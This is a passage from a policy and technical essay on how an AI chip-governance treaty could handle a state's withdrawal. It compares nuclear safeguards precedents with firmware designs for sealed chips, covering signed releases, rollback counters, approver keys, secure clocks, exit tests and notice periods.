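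States sometimes leave treaties citing another party's violations. Scher and colleagues note that the United States cited Russian violations when it withdrew in 2019 from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. In 2025, Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either. An exit rule for AI chips needs to allow justified withdrawals without giving departing states a reason to invent violations.

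Under the MIRI draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the complaint, the Executive Council can decide whether a violation took place. But if the Council works by consensus and the accused state sits on it, that state may be able to block any finding. The decision should therefore go to a panel on which neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote.

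Until the panel decided, perhaps within 30 days, C's chips would keep their existing limit. If the panel confirmed the violation, the limit on chips in B and C would rise to the size of the largest run A had completed, here 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This would let B and C match A without removing every limit. If A's chips remained unrestricted and A went on to larger runs, B and C would also need a general release that A could not veto. If the panel rejected the claim, C would leave on the ordinary terms.

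### Matching the setting to the circumstances

For a first agreement, the best default is probably a freeze with a parity rule, plus an end to C's supply of new chips. This keeps civilian services running, needs no baseline ruleset and doesn't give C a deadline for breaking the seals. It is also the easiest setting to reverse if C returns. Drafters should choose a different default where the seals are weak or a single large run could do irreparable harm.

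| Circumstances | Setting | Strongest objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seals are strong, C has few unsealed chips, and the other members control the supply of new ones. | Freeze, with parity | C has left but still cannot choose the rules on its own machines. | C accepted this when it joined, and A and B cannot loosen their own limit without loosening C's. The treaty can also end the freeze after a fixed number of years. |
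| One forbidden run could be catastrophic, and a reliable baseline ruleset exists. | Revert to the baseline | The setting punishes a lawful withdrawal and gives C a reason to attack the seals before it leaves. | C can reject an amendment without leaving. While it remains a member, inspectors have a chance to catch the tampering. |
| C has too little computing power to threaten the others. | Unlock C's chips only | Developers from other countries may move their work to C. | The exemption can cover a fixed list of chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell C more. |
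| C is a major AI power, and the others could not safely stay bound without it. | Unlock everyone's chips, in stages | One state can restart a race that endangers all of them. | C gains no head start by leaving, and the stages leave time for a new agreement. |
| Particular chips are missing, or C refuses to show that they are intact. | Lock down those chips temporarily | Foreign governments could use the off-switch for coercion. | The power covers only listed chips, needs a panel's approval and exempts approved medical and public services. |
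| The seals are unreliable, and C is leaving for reasons other than AI. | Remove the chips | A state that wants to build forbidden systems will refuse to hand them over. | Its refusal during the notice period warns the others while they can still respond. Hosting the largest clusters abroad from the start avoids the problem. |

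## What happened to nuclear material and equipment when states left

No state has left an agreement enforced by chips, so the closest precedents come from the civil nuclear industry. Countries have long promised not to make weapons with the reactors and fuel they buy. North Korea and the United Kingdom later left the arrangements under which foreign inspectors checked nuclear sites on their soil. In both cases the equipment stayed in the country, as C's million chips would.

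The main treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Most of its members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and have accepted IAEA safeguards, under which inspectors count their nuclear material and use seals and cameras to detect any diversion to weapons. A member may leave on three months' notice but must cite extraordinary events, as it must under the MIRI draft.

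### Two kinds of safeguards agreement

Whether safeguards continue after a state leaves the NPT depends on the kind of agreement it signed with the IAEA. Members without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive agreement, based on a model text called INFCIRC/153, which covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, wherever it came from. Under paragraph 26, the agreement remains in force as long as the state is a party to the NPT, according to the text in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). If the state leaves, the IAEA loses its right to inspect under that agreement, even for material that suppliers would have sold only to a member, which is equivalent to AI chips unlocking when a state leaves.

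An older model of safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/66, covers only specified items, such as a reactor or a shipment of fuel, usually because the supplier insisted on safeguards. It also covers what those items produce, so if a state uses plutonium from a supplied reactor to produce more plutonium, both batches are covered. According to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), the agency's Board agreed in 1973 that the duties attached to these items should last until the agency ended safeguards on them. The agency can end safeguards when, for example, the material has gone back to its supplier or become too diluted to use, or when the state has placed an equivalent amount of other material under safeguards.

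Leaving the NPT does not end an agreement of this type. The result resembles a freeze, since the state keeps the item and the old restriction still applies.

Under paragraph 24 of INFCIRC/153, a state's comprehensive safeguards agreement can suspend its older safeguards agreements while it is in force, so the older ones could resume if the state left the NPT. An AI treaty could do the same with chip supply contracts. If a state had bought chips under a contract that limited their use, the treaty would suspend that limit while the state was a member and restore it when the state left.

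An item-specific agreement can cover little of a state's nuclear program, as in Israel, which never joined the NPT. According to the IAEA study, safeguards there in 1989 applied to a 5-megawatt research reactor and some heavy water supplied by the United States. They did not apply to the larger reactor at the Negev Nuclear Research Centre, which is widely believed to have produced plutonium for Israeli weapons. A freeze on C's sealed chips would likewise not cover any chips C owned that lacked guarantee processors.

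INFCIRC/66 also covers plants that mix safeguarded material with other material. If the safeguarded part supplies at least 30 per cent of the fissionable isotopes in a blend and makes the rest more concentrated, the whole blend stays under safeguards. In most other cases, only a calculated portion does. An AI treaty would need a similar threshold for its restrictions to extend to a model that C had trained partly on sealed chips and partly on others.

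### North Korea from 1993 to 2003

North Korea signed an item-specific safeguards agreement for two research facilities in 1977, joined the NPT in 1985 and brought a comprehensive one into force in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). Within a year, the IAEA suspected that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993, the agency asked to inspect two sites thought to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused.

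On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April. On 11 May, the UN Security Council voted thirteen to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply. According to a United Nations account, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it was due to take effect.

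The NPT has no rule on whether a state can suspend its notice of withdrawal. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, reported at the time that Western governments held that North Korea was still a party and had to admit inspectors, while North Korea claimed that it had already left and had put its departure on hold only to allow talks.

The 1994 Agreed Framework made the disagreement less pressing. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors under IAEA monitoring and remain in the NPT. In return, it was to receive two power reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by 2003, according to NTI, an American non-profit.

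The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In December, North Korea told the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras from all nuclear facilities, or North Korea would remove them itself. The agency's Director General replied on 12 December that doing so would break the safeguards agreement, according to an IAEA (2002) report to its Board. Later that month, North Korean officials cut the seals, covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. They also ordered the inspectors out of the country, the official in charge of the inspections told the IAEA.

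North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, with effect from the next day. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, North Korea reasoned that it needed to wait only one more day because it had suspended its 1993 notice with one day left. If the suspension had cancelled that notice, a new three-month period would have run until 10 April 2003.

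More than twenty years later, the parties have still not settled whether North Korea left the NPT. At an NPT meeting in 2003, the chairman held on to North Korea's nameplate so that delegates did not have to decide whether it belonged on the table. Diplomats can work around such a disagreement, but if C says it has left and A and B say it has not, someone has to rule on C's status before a setting that reverts or unlocks C's chips on departure can operate.

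A freeze largely avoids this problem, because C's chips enforce the same limit before and after C leaves. The parties would still have to decide whether C could approve new rulesets and buy new chips. They could also rule out North Korea's argument about the missing day by stating that a state may revoke its notice of withdrawal but not pause it, and that a new notice restarts the full period.

### What was left of North Korea's obligations

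If the withdrawal was valid, it ended the comprehensive safeguards agreement, but not North Korea's responsibility for earlier breaches. The 1977 agreement might then have resumed for the two research facilities, depending on its terms. But the plutonium that mattered most came from another reactor, which North Korea had built itself and fuelled with its own uranium, so no supplier had a claim on the reactor or its fuel.

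The Security Council created a firmer obligation in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. In Resolution 1718, it demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and required it to comply with the NPT and its safeguards agreement. This duty applies whether or not North Korea is still a party. Governments have used it to justify sanctions. The IAEA has kept the case open, and its Director General was still reporting to the Board on North Korea in June 2025, according to the agency's chronology.

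None of this prevented North Korea from building weapons. In 2003 it restarted the reactor and said it had extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which the IAEA had kept under seal until December 2002. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new deal, but North Korea expelled them in 2009. It has tested nuclear weapons six times.

Even by its own account, North Korea was still in the NPT for a few weeks after it removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. An exit rule that took effect only on formal withdrawal would have come too late. Under an AI treaty, chips that depended on inspectors for their security would need a response to the loss of access itself, whatever C's legal status.

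### The United Kingdom's departure from Euratom

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) runs its own safeguards system alongside the IAEA's. The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave both the European Union and Euratom. It left in January 2020, but Euratom safeguards continued during a transition period until the end of that year. The two sides therefore had three years and nine months to prepare for the handover.

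The Withdrawal Agreement gave the United Kingdom ownership of Euratom's safeguards equipment in Britain, including seals, cameras and measuring instruments, so working cameras in plutonium stores could stay in place. The United Kingdom had to reimburse the European Union for the equipment's value in Euratom's accounts.

Nuclear material needed separate terms because Euratom formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in its member states, while companies and governments hold the right to use them. When the transition ended, ownership of the material in Britain passed from Euratom to those who held the right to use it. If the new owner was in one of the remaining member states, Euratom kept some powers over the material, including over its storage and export. An AI treaty could similarly let a company from A keep the chips it owned in C, while A kept some control over where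 they went.

Britain also had to replace Euratom's inspections. In June 2018 it signed a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA, along with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Britain's own nuclear regulator took over from Euratom at 23:00 on 31 December 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a website run by Hiroshima Prefecture. The Withdrawal Agreement required the new domestic system to match Euratom's in effectiveness and coverage, and the IAEA kept its right to inspect civil facilities. The government negotiated new nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia so that trade in fuel and equipment could continue.

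The British case shows that a state can leave a safeguards system without a gap in supervision if both sides want this and have enough time. It is weak evidence about what happens when a state leaves to escape the rules. Britain already had nuclear weapons, which the NPT allows it to keep, so it didn't need to divert civil material to obtain them. It also had a commercial reason to reassure its suppliers.

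For chips, the independent inspector matters more than the sale of equipment. An international body that C still belonged to could take over the landmarks that check where C's chips are, much as the IAEA kept inspecting in Britain.

### Attempts to make safeguards outlast withdrawal

Suppliers can write a right of return into the sale, and US law requires most American nuclear cooperation agreements to include one. The United States may demand its material and equipment back, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium made with them, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Statute also allows the agency's Board to call for the return of items supplied through the agency if a state breaks the rules and does not correct the breach.

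A right of return is hard to enforce without help from the state holding the items. Spent fuel is intensely radioactive and must be moved in heavy shielded containers, and a government that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to load them. The right also covers only items another country supplied, so it would not have applied to the reactor North Korea built itself.

After North Korea's withdrawal, Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, proposed that the Security Council agree on a general response before the next case arose. If the IAEA had found a state in breach and the state then left the NPT, the Council would treat its departure as a threat to international peace. The material and equipment it had acquired or made under its comprehensive safeguards agreement would remain under safeguards. He also suggested that states with sensitive facilities,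 such as uranium enrichment plants, sign an additional agreement on the INFCIRC/66 model, which would stay in force if they left the NPT.

Goldschmidt wanted to act early because he thought governments would accept a general rule more easily than one aimed at a particular state. Once a crisis has begun, a permanent member of the Council may veto action against an ally. But many non-aligned governments regard withdrawal as a sovereign right and oppose adding conditions that the NPT does not contain. The Council has never adopted his proposal as a binding rule.

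The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887 in September 2009. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also asked exporting countries to require that buyers return the items on demand and that safeguards on those items continue if the buyer ends its agreement with the IAEA. These requests are not binding, so their effect depends on each supplier's contracts, and they do not cover plants a state builds for itself.

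Governments were still discussing the problem in 2024, when eleven states submitted the Vienna Group of Ten's paper *Addressing "Vienna issues"* to a preparatory meeting for the next NPT review. Its full title lists "discouraging withdrawal" as one of its subjects.

People drafting an AI chip agreement would be in a stronger position because they can put the exit rule on the chips before delivery. Freezing the chips when state C left would then not require a Security Council vote. States would raise their political objections earlier, when deciding whether to join on those terms.

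### Iran's position in December 2026

Iran may become the next test of these rules, but as of early December 2026 it is still a party to the NPT. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September 2026, members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill to its presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Parliament has registered ten such proposals, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, which cites Al Jazeera.

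In late November Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said members could urgently pass a law to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty once the country's leadership decided to do so, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). The Foreign Ministry's spokesman said there was no decision to leave and that Iran observes its obligations while it remains a party, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*.

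If Iran leaves the NPT, its comprehensive safeguards agreement will lapse. The IAEA's 1989 study records that the agreement follows the standard text, which ties its duration to NPT membership. The study also mentions an agreement, made through the IAEA, for Argentina to supply fuel for Iran's research reactor. Iran's promise not to use that fuel for military purposes could survive its withdrawal. But the IAEA is mainly concerned about the uranium that Iran enriched in its own plants, including about 440 kilograms at 60 per cent by the agency's estimate in June 2025. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. An agreement covering only supplied items would probably not apply to this uranium.

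### What carries over to chips

A sealed chip with a working guarantee processor would keep blocking runs above 10²⁶ FLOP even after C had turned off every camera and expelled every inspector. No IAEA seal can do this. The seals on North Korea's plutonium plant could only show that someone had opened it, and officials removed them within days. Nuclear material also has no built-in mechanism to prevent its use in a bomb.

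The supply chain also makes chips easier to control than nuclear material and equipment. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that a few firms dominate the production of advanced chips, while uranium and the equipment to process it are more widely available. North Korea could make plutonium without a foreign supplier, but C would have had to buy most or all of its advanced chips abroad. Rules attached to supplied items would therefore cover nearly all of C's computing power, apart from chips it had smuggled or bought before the agreement.

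After a state withdrew, AI training would be harder to detect than nuclear activity. Baker points out that enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, which inspectors can sample some distance away, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. A nuclear test shakes the ground and leaves traces in the air, but C could complete a forbidden training run without producing any comparable signal. If C's seals failed, A and B might not find out until C released or used the model.

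The nuclear record is also a poor guide to how much time the other states would have. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon three years and nine months after announcing its withdrawal from the NPT, which left time for several rounds of negotiations. C could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on its unlocked chips in about a month, less than the three months' notice the NPT requires.

Chips become outdated much faster than nuclear material decays. Plutonium-239, the isotope used in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so safeguards on it have to last indefinitely. A chip stays useful for frontier AI work for perhaps three to four years. This makes a freeze easier for C to accept, because C would soon replace the restricted chips anyway if it could obtain new ones. It also supports ending the freeze after a fixed number of years, although the treaty should account for the size of C's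 stock, because a million old chips working together could still do a great deal of training.

The same short life makes a right of return less useful for chips than for nuclear material. If C disputed the demand for three years before returning its chips, A and B would receive outdated hardware, and C would already have gained most of the benefit. A supplier that recovered plutonium after three years would still be taking away material for a bomb. A right to recover chips therefore needs a deadline of weeks or months, and the chips should stay under their old limit until they are returned.

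Restrictions that extend to an item's products would also be harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the amount with a reactor's records, but C could copy a model trained on sealed chips any number of times, delete its certificate and run it on unsealed chips. Inspectors under an AI treaty could not expect to keep track of everything the restricted equipment had produced, as they can under INFCIRC/66.

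## Building the exit rules into keys, firmware and clocks

A sealed chip can keep enforcing a limit after the inspectors have left, but only if its designers have turned the treaty's exit terms into steps that a guarantee processor can carry out. The processor can check the signatures on a message, read its clock and detect that an expected message has not arrived, but it cannot determine what C's foreign minister announced or whether A and B accept it.

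C can also block messages that it doesn't want its own chips to receive. Any treaty measure that C dislikes must therefore take effect on those chips when no message arrives.

Two of the four exit settings meet this condition easily, because chips lock down when their licences run out and revert to the baseline when their ruleset expires. An unlock needs a signed release, which C would gladly install but A and B might refuse to sign. A freeze has the same weakness, because it needs a signed release to replace the ordinary ruleset before that ruleset expires.

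The approvers can avoid this by signing the exit release in advance. Whenever A, B and C signed a new ruleset, they would also sign a companion release for departing states, with the same limit but no expiry date. Chips would store it without applying it. *RFC 9124*, Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz's technical guide to firmware updates for connected devices, similarly advises that when a product's maker is about to stop issuing updates, the product's last valid firmware should have no expiry date.

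C must not be able to activate the companion release alone. Otherwise it could do so secretly on a few thousand chips while still a member, and those chips would never have to accept a lower limit. Activation should require both C's signed notice of withdrawal and a signed certificate from the treaty's depositary, the body that keeps its official records. The depositary would issue the certificate when the notice period ends, and only if C had given its notice publicly. To make the depositary harder to pressure, three neutral states could each hold a key, with any two able to sign.

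### A message for each event

The scheme in the table is only a sketch, and it assumes that C's chips freeze when C leaves.

| Event | Message | Who signs | What happens if no message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock over an amendment | Extension of the current ruleset | Two of the three approvers | The ruleset expires, and chips fall back to the baseline or stop. |
| Suspension | Extension for C's chips only, with a final date | Two of the three approvers | The ruleset on C's chips expires. |
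| Notice of withdrawal | Dated notice with the planned exit date | C | C remains a member, and its key still counts. |
| Change of mind | Revocation of the notice | C | The notice stands, and the depositary may certify the exit. |
| Exit | Certificate that the notice period has ended and C has not revoked its notice | Depositary | C's key still counts, and its chips stay on the ordinary ruleset until it expires. |
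| Disputed withdrawal | Ruling on whether C has left | A panel without votes for the states in dispute | C's key still counts, and its chips stay on the ordinary ruleset. |
| Another state's violation | Higher limit for the states that kept the rules | The same kind of panel | The existing limit stays. |
| Collapse | General release | Every remaining approver | Members' rulesets expire, and chips that are already frozen keep their limit. |

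C can sign a notice alone because the notice changes no limit. A general release frees every chip, so every remaining approver must sign it. The panel needs a deadline for ruling on a disputed withdrawal, because C can block new rulesets in A and B until it rules.

Each message should name the agreement, the state and the chips it covers. Moran and colleagues require devices to apply only firmware intended for them, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an operating licence could include the chip's identity. The messages can still reach chips that their owners keep off the internet. Petrie and Aarne point out that licences can arrive by any channel, including a data diode, which lets data in but not out.

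### Why a return to old rules needs a new version

Digital signatures do not expire, so if A, B and C signed a firmware version three years ago, their signatures are still valid today, even if engineers have since found serious flaws in it. Rollback protection addresses this with a counter that can only go up.

CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes a current method of blocking older firmware, written for an open-source security block that chipmakers can build into their processors. Each signed firmware image carries a version number, and the chip's fuses record the lowest number it will accept. When the chip receives an image with a higher number and valid signatures, it burns fuses to raise the minimum. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse, so the older image stays unusable.

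Suppose the treaty says that a departing state returns to the limit that applied before the latest amendment:

- *Version 7* sets a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. The counter on every chip stands at 7.
- *Version 8* cuts the limit to 10²⁵ and repairs a flaw in the way chips count operations. All three states sign it, and the counters move to 8.
- C leaves, and its operators load the old version 7 file. The signatures are valid, but the chips refuse the file because 7 is lower than 8.
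- Engineers put the 10²⁶ limit into version 8's repaired firmware and call the result *version 9*. With the right signatures, C's chips install it, and their counters move to 9.

The counter compares only version numbers, so version 9 can contain an older limit. But version 9 should not be a copy of version 7, because that would bring back the flaw.

If the approvers waited to sign version 9 until C was leaving, A and B could refuse and leave C's chips at 10²⁵. The approvers should therefore sign it on the same day as version 8, as its companion. Ordinary rulesets could take even numbers and companion releases odd ones, so that A and B would go on to version 10 while C's chips stayed at 9. C's chips can skip numbers because the counter rejects only lower ones. Skipping also lets them follow the parity rule, under which C's frozen chips accept any looser limit that A and B sign for themselves.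 If version 12 raised that limit to 10²⁷, C's chips could install it too.

The counter also needs protection. The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, describes a "fast-forward attack", in which someone raises a version number so far that no later release can exceed it. Chips could reject any update that raises the number by more than, say, 100. The counter must also be long enough to last the chip's lifetime, because it can never restart from zero. A chip that burned one fuse for each monthly ruleset would need 96 fuses for eight years of use.

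### Removing a departed approver's key

Each chip needs a list of approvers' keys and the number of signatures required, because version numbers don't determine who may sign. Under The Update Framework, a new key list must meet the signature requirements of both the old list and the new one. Its version number must be exactly one higher than the old list's, so a device that has been switched off for a year must check every list it missed, in order, against the one before.

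Suppose key list 4 names states A, B and C and requires all three signatures. After C leaves, A and B write list 5, which names only themselves and requires two signatures. A chip installs list 5 only if it has the three signatures required by list 4, including C's. C can therefore veto its own removal and every later ruleset and repair for chips in A and B, even though it has left the agreement.

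This veto would be temporary, because new chips could ship with list 5. But A and B would have to wait three or four years for their existing chips to become obsolete.

If list 4 had required only two signatures, A and B could have installed list 5 themselves. They could also have done so while C was a loyal member, the day after it voted against them. Any method of removing an approver that has left carries some risk that the others will use it to expel a current member.

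The drafters could put the removal rule into the firmware from the start. Once a chip received C's notice and the depositary's certificate, it would stop counting C's key and reduce the number of required signatures from three to two. If it removed the key without reducing the number, the remaining keys could never provide enough signatures to approve anything.

A and B could not start this process, because it needs a notice signed by C. But they might exploit a notice that C had given as a bargaining move. Suppose C gave notice in March and revoked it in August. If the chips dropped C's key automatically when the notice period ended, A and B could expel C by keeping the revocation from their own chips. The certificate prevents this if the depositary is honest. The certificate doesn't help if C leaves without signing a notice, so the panel would also need the power to certify a departure.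 If A and B controlled the panel, they could use that power against a member.

Another remedy is for chips to lower the threshold from three signatures to two if they have received nothing from C for six months. This would also help if C's government collapsed. However, A and B control what reaches their own chips, so they could discard C's messages for six months. They could also propose only rulesets that C was bound to refuse, so that C appeared absent.

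C could protect itself by signing a monthly message confirming only that it was still a member. Chips in A and B could include the latest message in their attestations, so C could check that its messages were arriving. But a hostile C could keep its veto after leaving by continuing to send these messages.

Approver keys could also expire. If each key lasted a year and needed two approvers' signatures for renewal, C's key would lapse within a year of its departure. But A and B could also expel C while it was still a member by refusing to renew its key, without accusing it of anything. If C could renew its key alone, it would be safe from this but would never lose its veto, even after leaving. The depositary could instead routinely renew every member's key. The expiry dates should be staggered, because if every key lapsed during one long dispute, nobody could sign a new list.

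A removal rule that starts with C's own notice is probably the safest of these, and keys renewed by the depositary could cover a state that leaves without notice. Both give the depositary a good deal of power, so C also needs protection against a mistaken or dishonest certificate. For the first 90 days after a removal, chips in A and B might accept only stricter rules, which would give C time to appeal before the others could loosen the rules without it.

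### Chips that nobody inspects

While C is a member, its chip owners must install repairs because their updates expire quickly. With a companion release that has no expiry date, they would no longer have to, and C would benefit from a flaw that lifted the limit.

A and B could insist that the firmware on frozen chips expire after a year, even though the limit did not. If C failed to install an update by then, its chips would fall back to the baseline. But whoever issued the updates could shut down C's frontier research by withholding one, which the companion release was meant to prevent. C would also have good reason to suspect that foreign firmware contained undisclosed functions.

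Part of the answer could be to split control of firmware updates between two parties. Moran and colleagues describe devices on which one party has the right to write firmware and another has the right to approve it as fit for use, and the device installs nothing without proof of both. If a neutral body wrote the repairs and C's engineers approved them, C could make sure that they did not tighten the limit. C could also refuse the repairs, but its chips would then stay unpatched.

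Giving C a reason to want the updates may work better than a deadline. When the parity rule entitles C to a looser limit, the new limit and support for new number formats could come only in releases that also contain the latest repairs. A and B should still prepare for some of the frozen chips to escape the rules. Their own chips should stop accepting receipts from any firmware version with a known flaw, because such a receipt might understate the computation that went into a model.

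The enclosures also have to last longer without inspections. Aarne and Petrie expect even a ruleset-based agreement to need some inspections, because nobody could fully trust the tamper protection to hold unsupervised. If inspectors visit every three months, someone trying to break a seal has at most three months before the next visit. After C has expelled the inspectors, the seal has to hold for as long as the chip remains useful for frontier work. Petrie and Aarne put that at 2.7 to 3.9 years for a new chip, about 11 to 16 times the three months between visits.

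Batteries could go flat in that time. An enclosure that actively monitors for tampering needs one to protect the chip while the power is off. If the chip treats a flat battery as tampering and wipes its keys, C's frozen chips will stop working one by one, and the freeze will turn into a slow lock-down. If it ignores the flat battery, it will lose part of its protection. Petrie and Aarne discuss an alternative in which the chip derives a secret key from physical properties of the enclosure, so that damage to the enclosure destroys the key. This needs no battery, but it may respond too slowly to some attacks unless active sensors back it up.

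False alarms would also be harder to deal with after C left. If one chip in a thousand wrongly disabled itself each year, C would lose 1,000 of its million chips. As a member, C could ask inspectors to confirm the faults and supply replacements, but after leaving it might suspect sabotage.

A frozen chip may also have to rely on the same signature method for the rest of its life. An update could replace a weakened method on a member's chips, but C might decline that update. Petrie and Aarne recommend methods that a quantum computer could not break.

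### Tests before deployment

The parties should test all this on a fairly large sample of finished chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one device in every thousand. At that rate, if someone had compromised 1,000 chips, the examiners would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects one chip in a thousand, they would need to test about 3,000 chips.

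Three teams would rehearse an exit by playing A, B and C on test chips whose clocks they could set forward. They would use keys that no deployed chip accepts, so a leaked test message could do no harm. C's team would give notice and let the notice period run out. The chips pass if those in C keep working past the old expiry date and still stop at 10²⁶ FLOP, and if A and B can then install a ruleset without C. The teams should repeat the exercise with a revocation on the last day, and again with chips that were switched off throughout the notice period.

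A rehearsal is particularly important for one design that Aarne and Petrie describe, in which two rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor and the device locks down if the processors' outputs differ. If the blocs' engineers interpret the exit rule slightly differently, a lawful withdrawal could shut down every chip that C owns.

The second test uses invalid exit messages. Some would lack a signature or name the wrong state. Others would be genuine but out of date, such as a notice that C had already revoked. Another message should carry the same state's signature twice, because The Update Framework counts each key only once. The chips should reject all of these messages and keep enforcing the current rules. They should still be able to install a valid update afterwards, as any device should under The Update Framework after a failed update.

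The parties should then work out what would happen if a false message got through, perhaps because someone had stolen the depositary's keys. Under a freeze, C would wrongly lose its vote, but its chips would keep the same limit. Under an unlock, a single false message could free a million chips from the limit. The message could not set off the physical tamper response in either case, because Petrie and colleagues keep that response separate from the guarantee processor to prevent this.

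To test what happens when a key is lost, the teams would destroy C's signing key and see whether C could register a new one. If changing the key list requires all three signatures, nobody can change it after the loss. If it requires two, A and B can approve C's new key, but they can also expel C by refusing.

Commercial update systems avoid this problem by using two levels of key. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide for users of one such system, explains that a customer who loses the key for signing updates can create another if they still have the more closely guarded root key. Each approver could keep a recovery key in a separate vault that can only name a new signing key for the same state. C could then recover without asking A or B. The test should also cover the loss of both keys, after which C would need the panel to confirm its identity.

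The last test is to stop the clock. Moran and colleagues define a secure clock as one that only moves forward, even through power cuts and firmware updates. They warn that if the time source is faulty, a device may accept an old update as new. If a chip's clock stopped, its ruleset would never expire, so C could keep using an old limit while it was still a member. A fast clock would be just as harmful, because a staged unlock would arrive years early.

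A chip could compare the clock with a count of its own processing cycles. If the count rose while the clock stood still, the chip would request a time message signed by at least two states. It would keep running for a few days while it waited, then fall back to the baseline or stop until the message arrived. It should not wipe its keys, since an honest owner may have a broken clock.

Some designs depend less on the time of day. Petrie and Aarne mention using the cycle counter instead of a clock, but note that an owner could leave chips idle to save up permitted use. Licences for a set amount of computing work, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes, need no clock. In Petrie's off-switch design, the chip sends out one-time numbers, which can tie each new licence to a particular request. The roughly 10 kilobytes of outgoing data may worry operators of isolated data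 centres. Once C's chips have switched to the companion release, they have no expiry date to check, so a later clock failure would not affect the limit.

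## Setting the notice period and supervising the departure

C's chips can only apply an exit setting once the treaty has fixed the date C's withdrawal takes effect. C will probably want an early date, while A and B will want time to prepare. The published proposals range from four to twelve months' notice, mainly because the notice period serves different purposes in them.

### Four, six or twelve months

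Finke recommends four months' notice because of a possible threat from outside the agreement. A non-member that has been well behind in AI could acquire enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre for them. Members need to be able to leave before it catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A member that gave four months' notice when construction began would therefore be out of the agreement by the time the site opened. Finke assumes that members have no reliable way to predict or prevent such a build-up, and notes that construction could become faster.

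Scher and colleagues chose 12 months for the MIRI draft because the departing state has a lot to do before it leaves, including removing or destroying its large chip clusters. They think the notice period has to be long enough to take away C's capacity, while Finke thinks it has to be short enough for C to use that capacity against a rival.

The third proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), lies between the two. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require a withdrawing state to give six months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. The draft gives no reason for the six-month period, which would be too long for Finke's scenario and is half of what Scher and colleagues allow for removal.

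Most arms control treaties have short notice periods. The NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and New START all set three months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention sets 90 days. (Finke's appendix lists six months for the NPT, but Article X of the treaty sets three.) The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the first START treaty required six months. The Outer Space Treaty and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons require a year. In a study Finke cites of 86 international agreements of many kinds, four months would be at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

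These treaties are weak precedents for the MIRI draft, because none makes a departing state give up its equipment during the notice period. They are closer to what Finke has in mind, since a state that leaves can start building weapons as soon as the notice period ends.

Finke's reason for a short notice period holds only if C's chips unlock when it leaves. If they were frozen, C could leave in four months and still be unable to match E, because its chips would stop at 10²⁶ FLOP. If C had to remove its chips, leaving would make it weaker. In either case, the members need a way to raise their limit together. The panel that rules on cheating could also confirm that E was able to exceed the limit, and the members' chips would then accept a limit high enough to match E. No member would have to leave to do this, so the drafters could make the notice period as long as a proper inspection requires.

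### How quickly C could train a forbidden model

The time needed for a training run is

t = F / (N × s),

where F is the total number of operations, N the number of chips and s the useful operations each chip performs per second. As in the earlier examples, s is 4 × 10¹⁴, or 40 per cent of an H100's top speed. The table also assumes that all the chips work on one run without interruption.

| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
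|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

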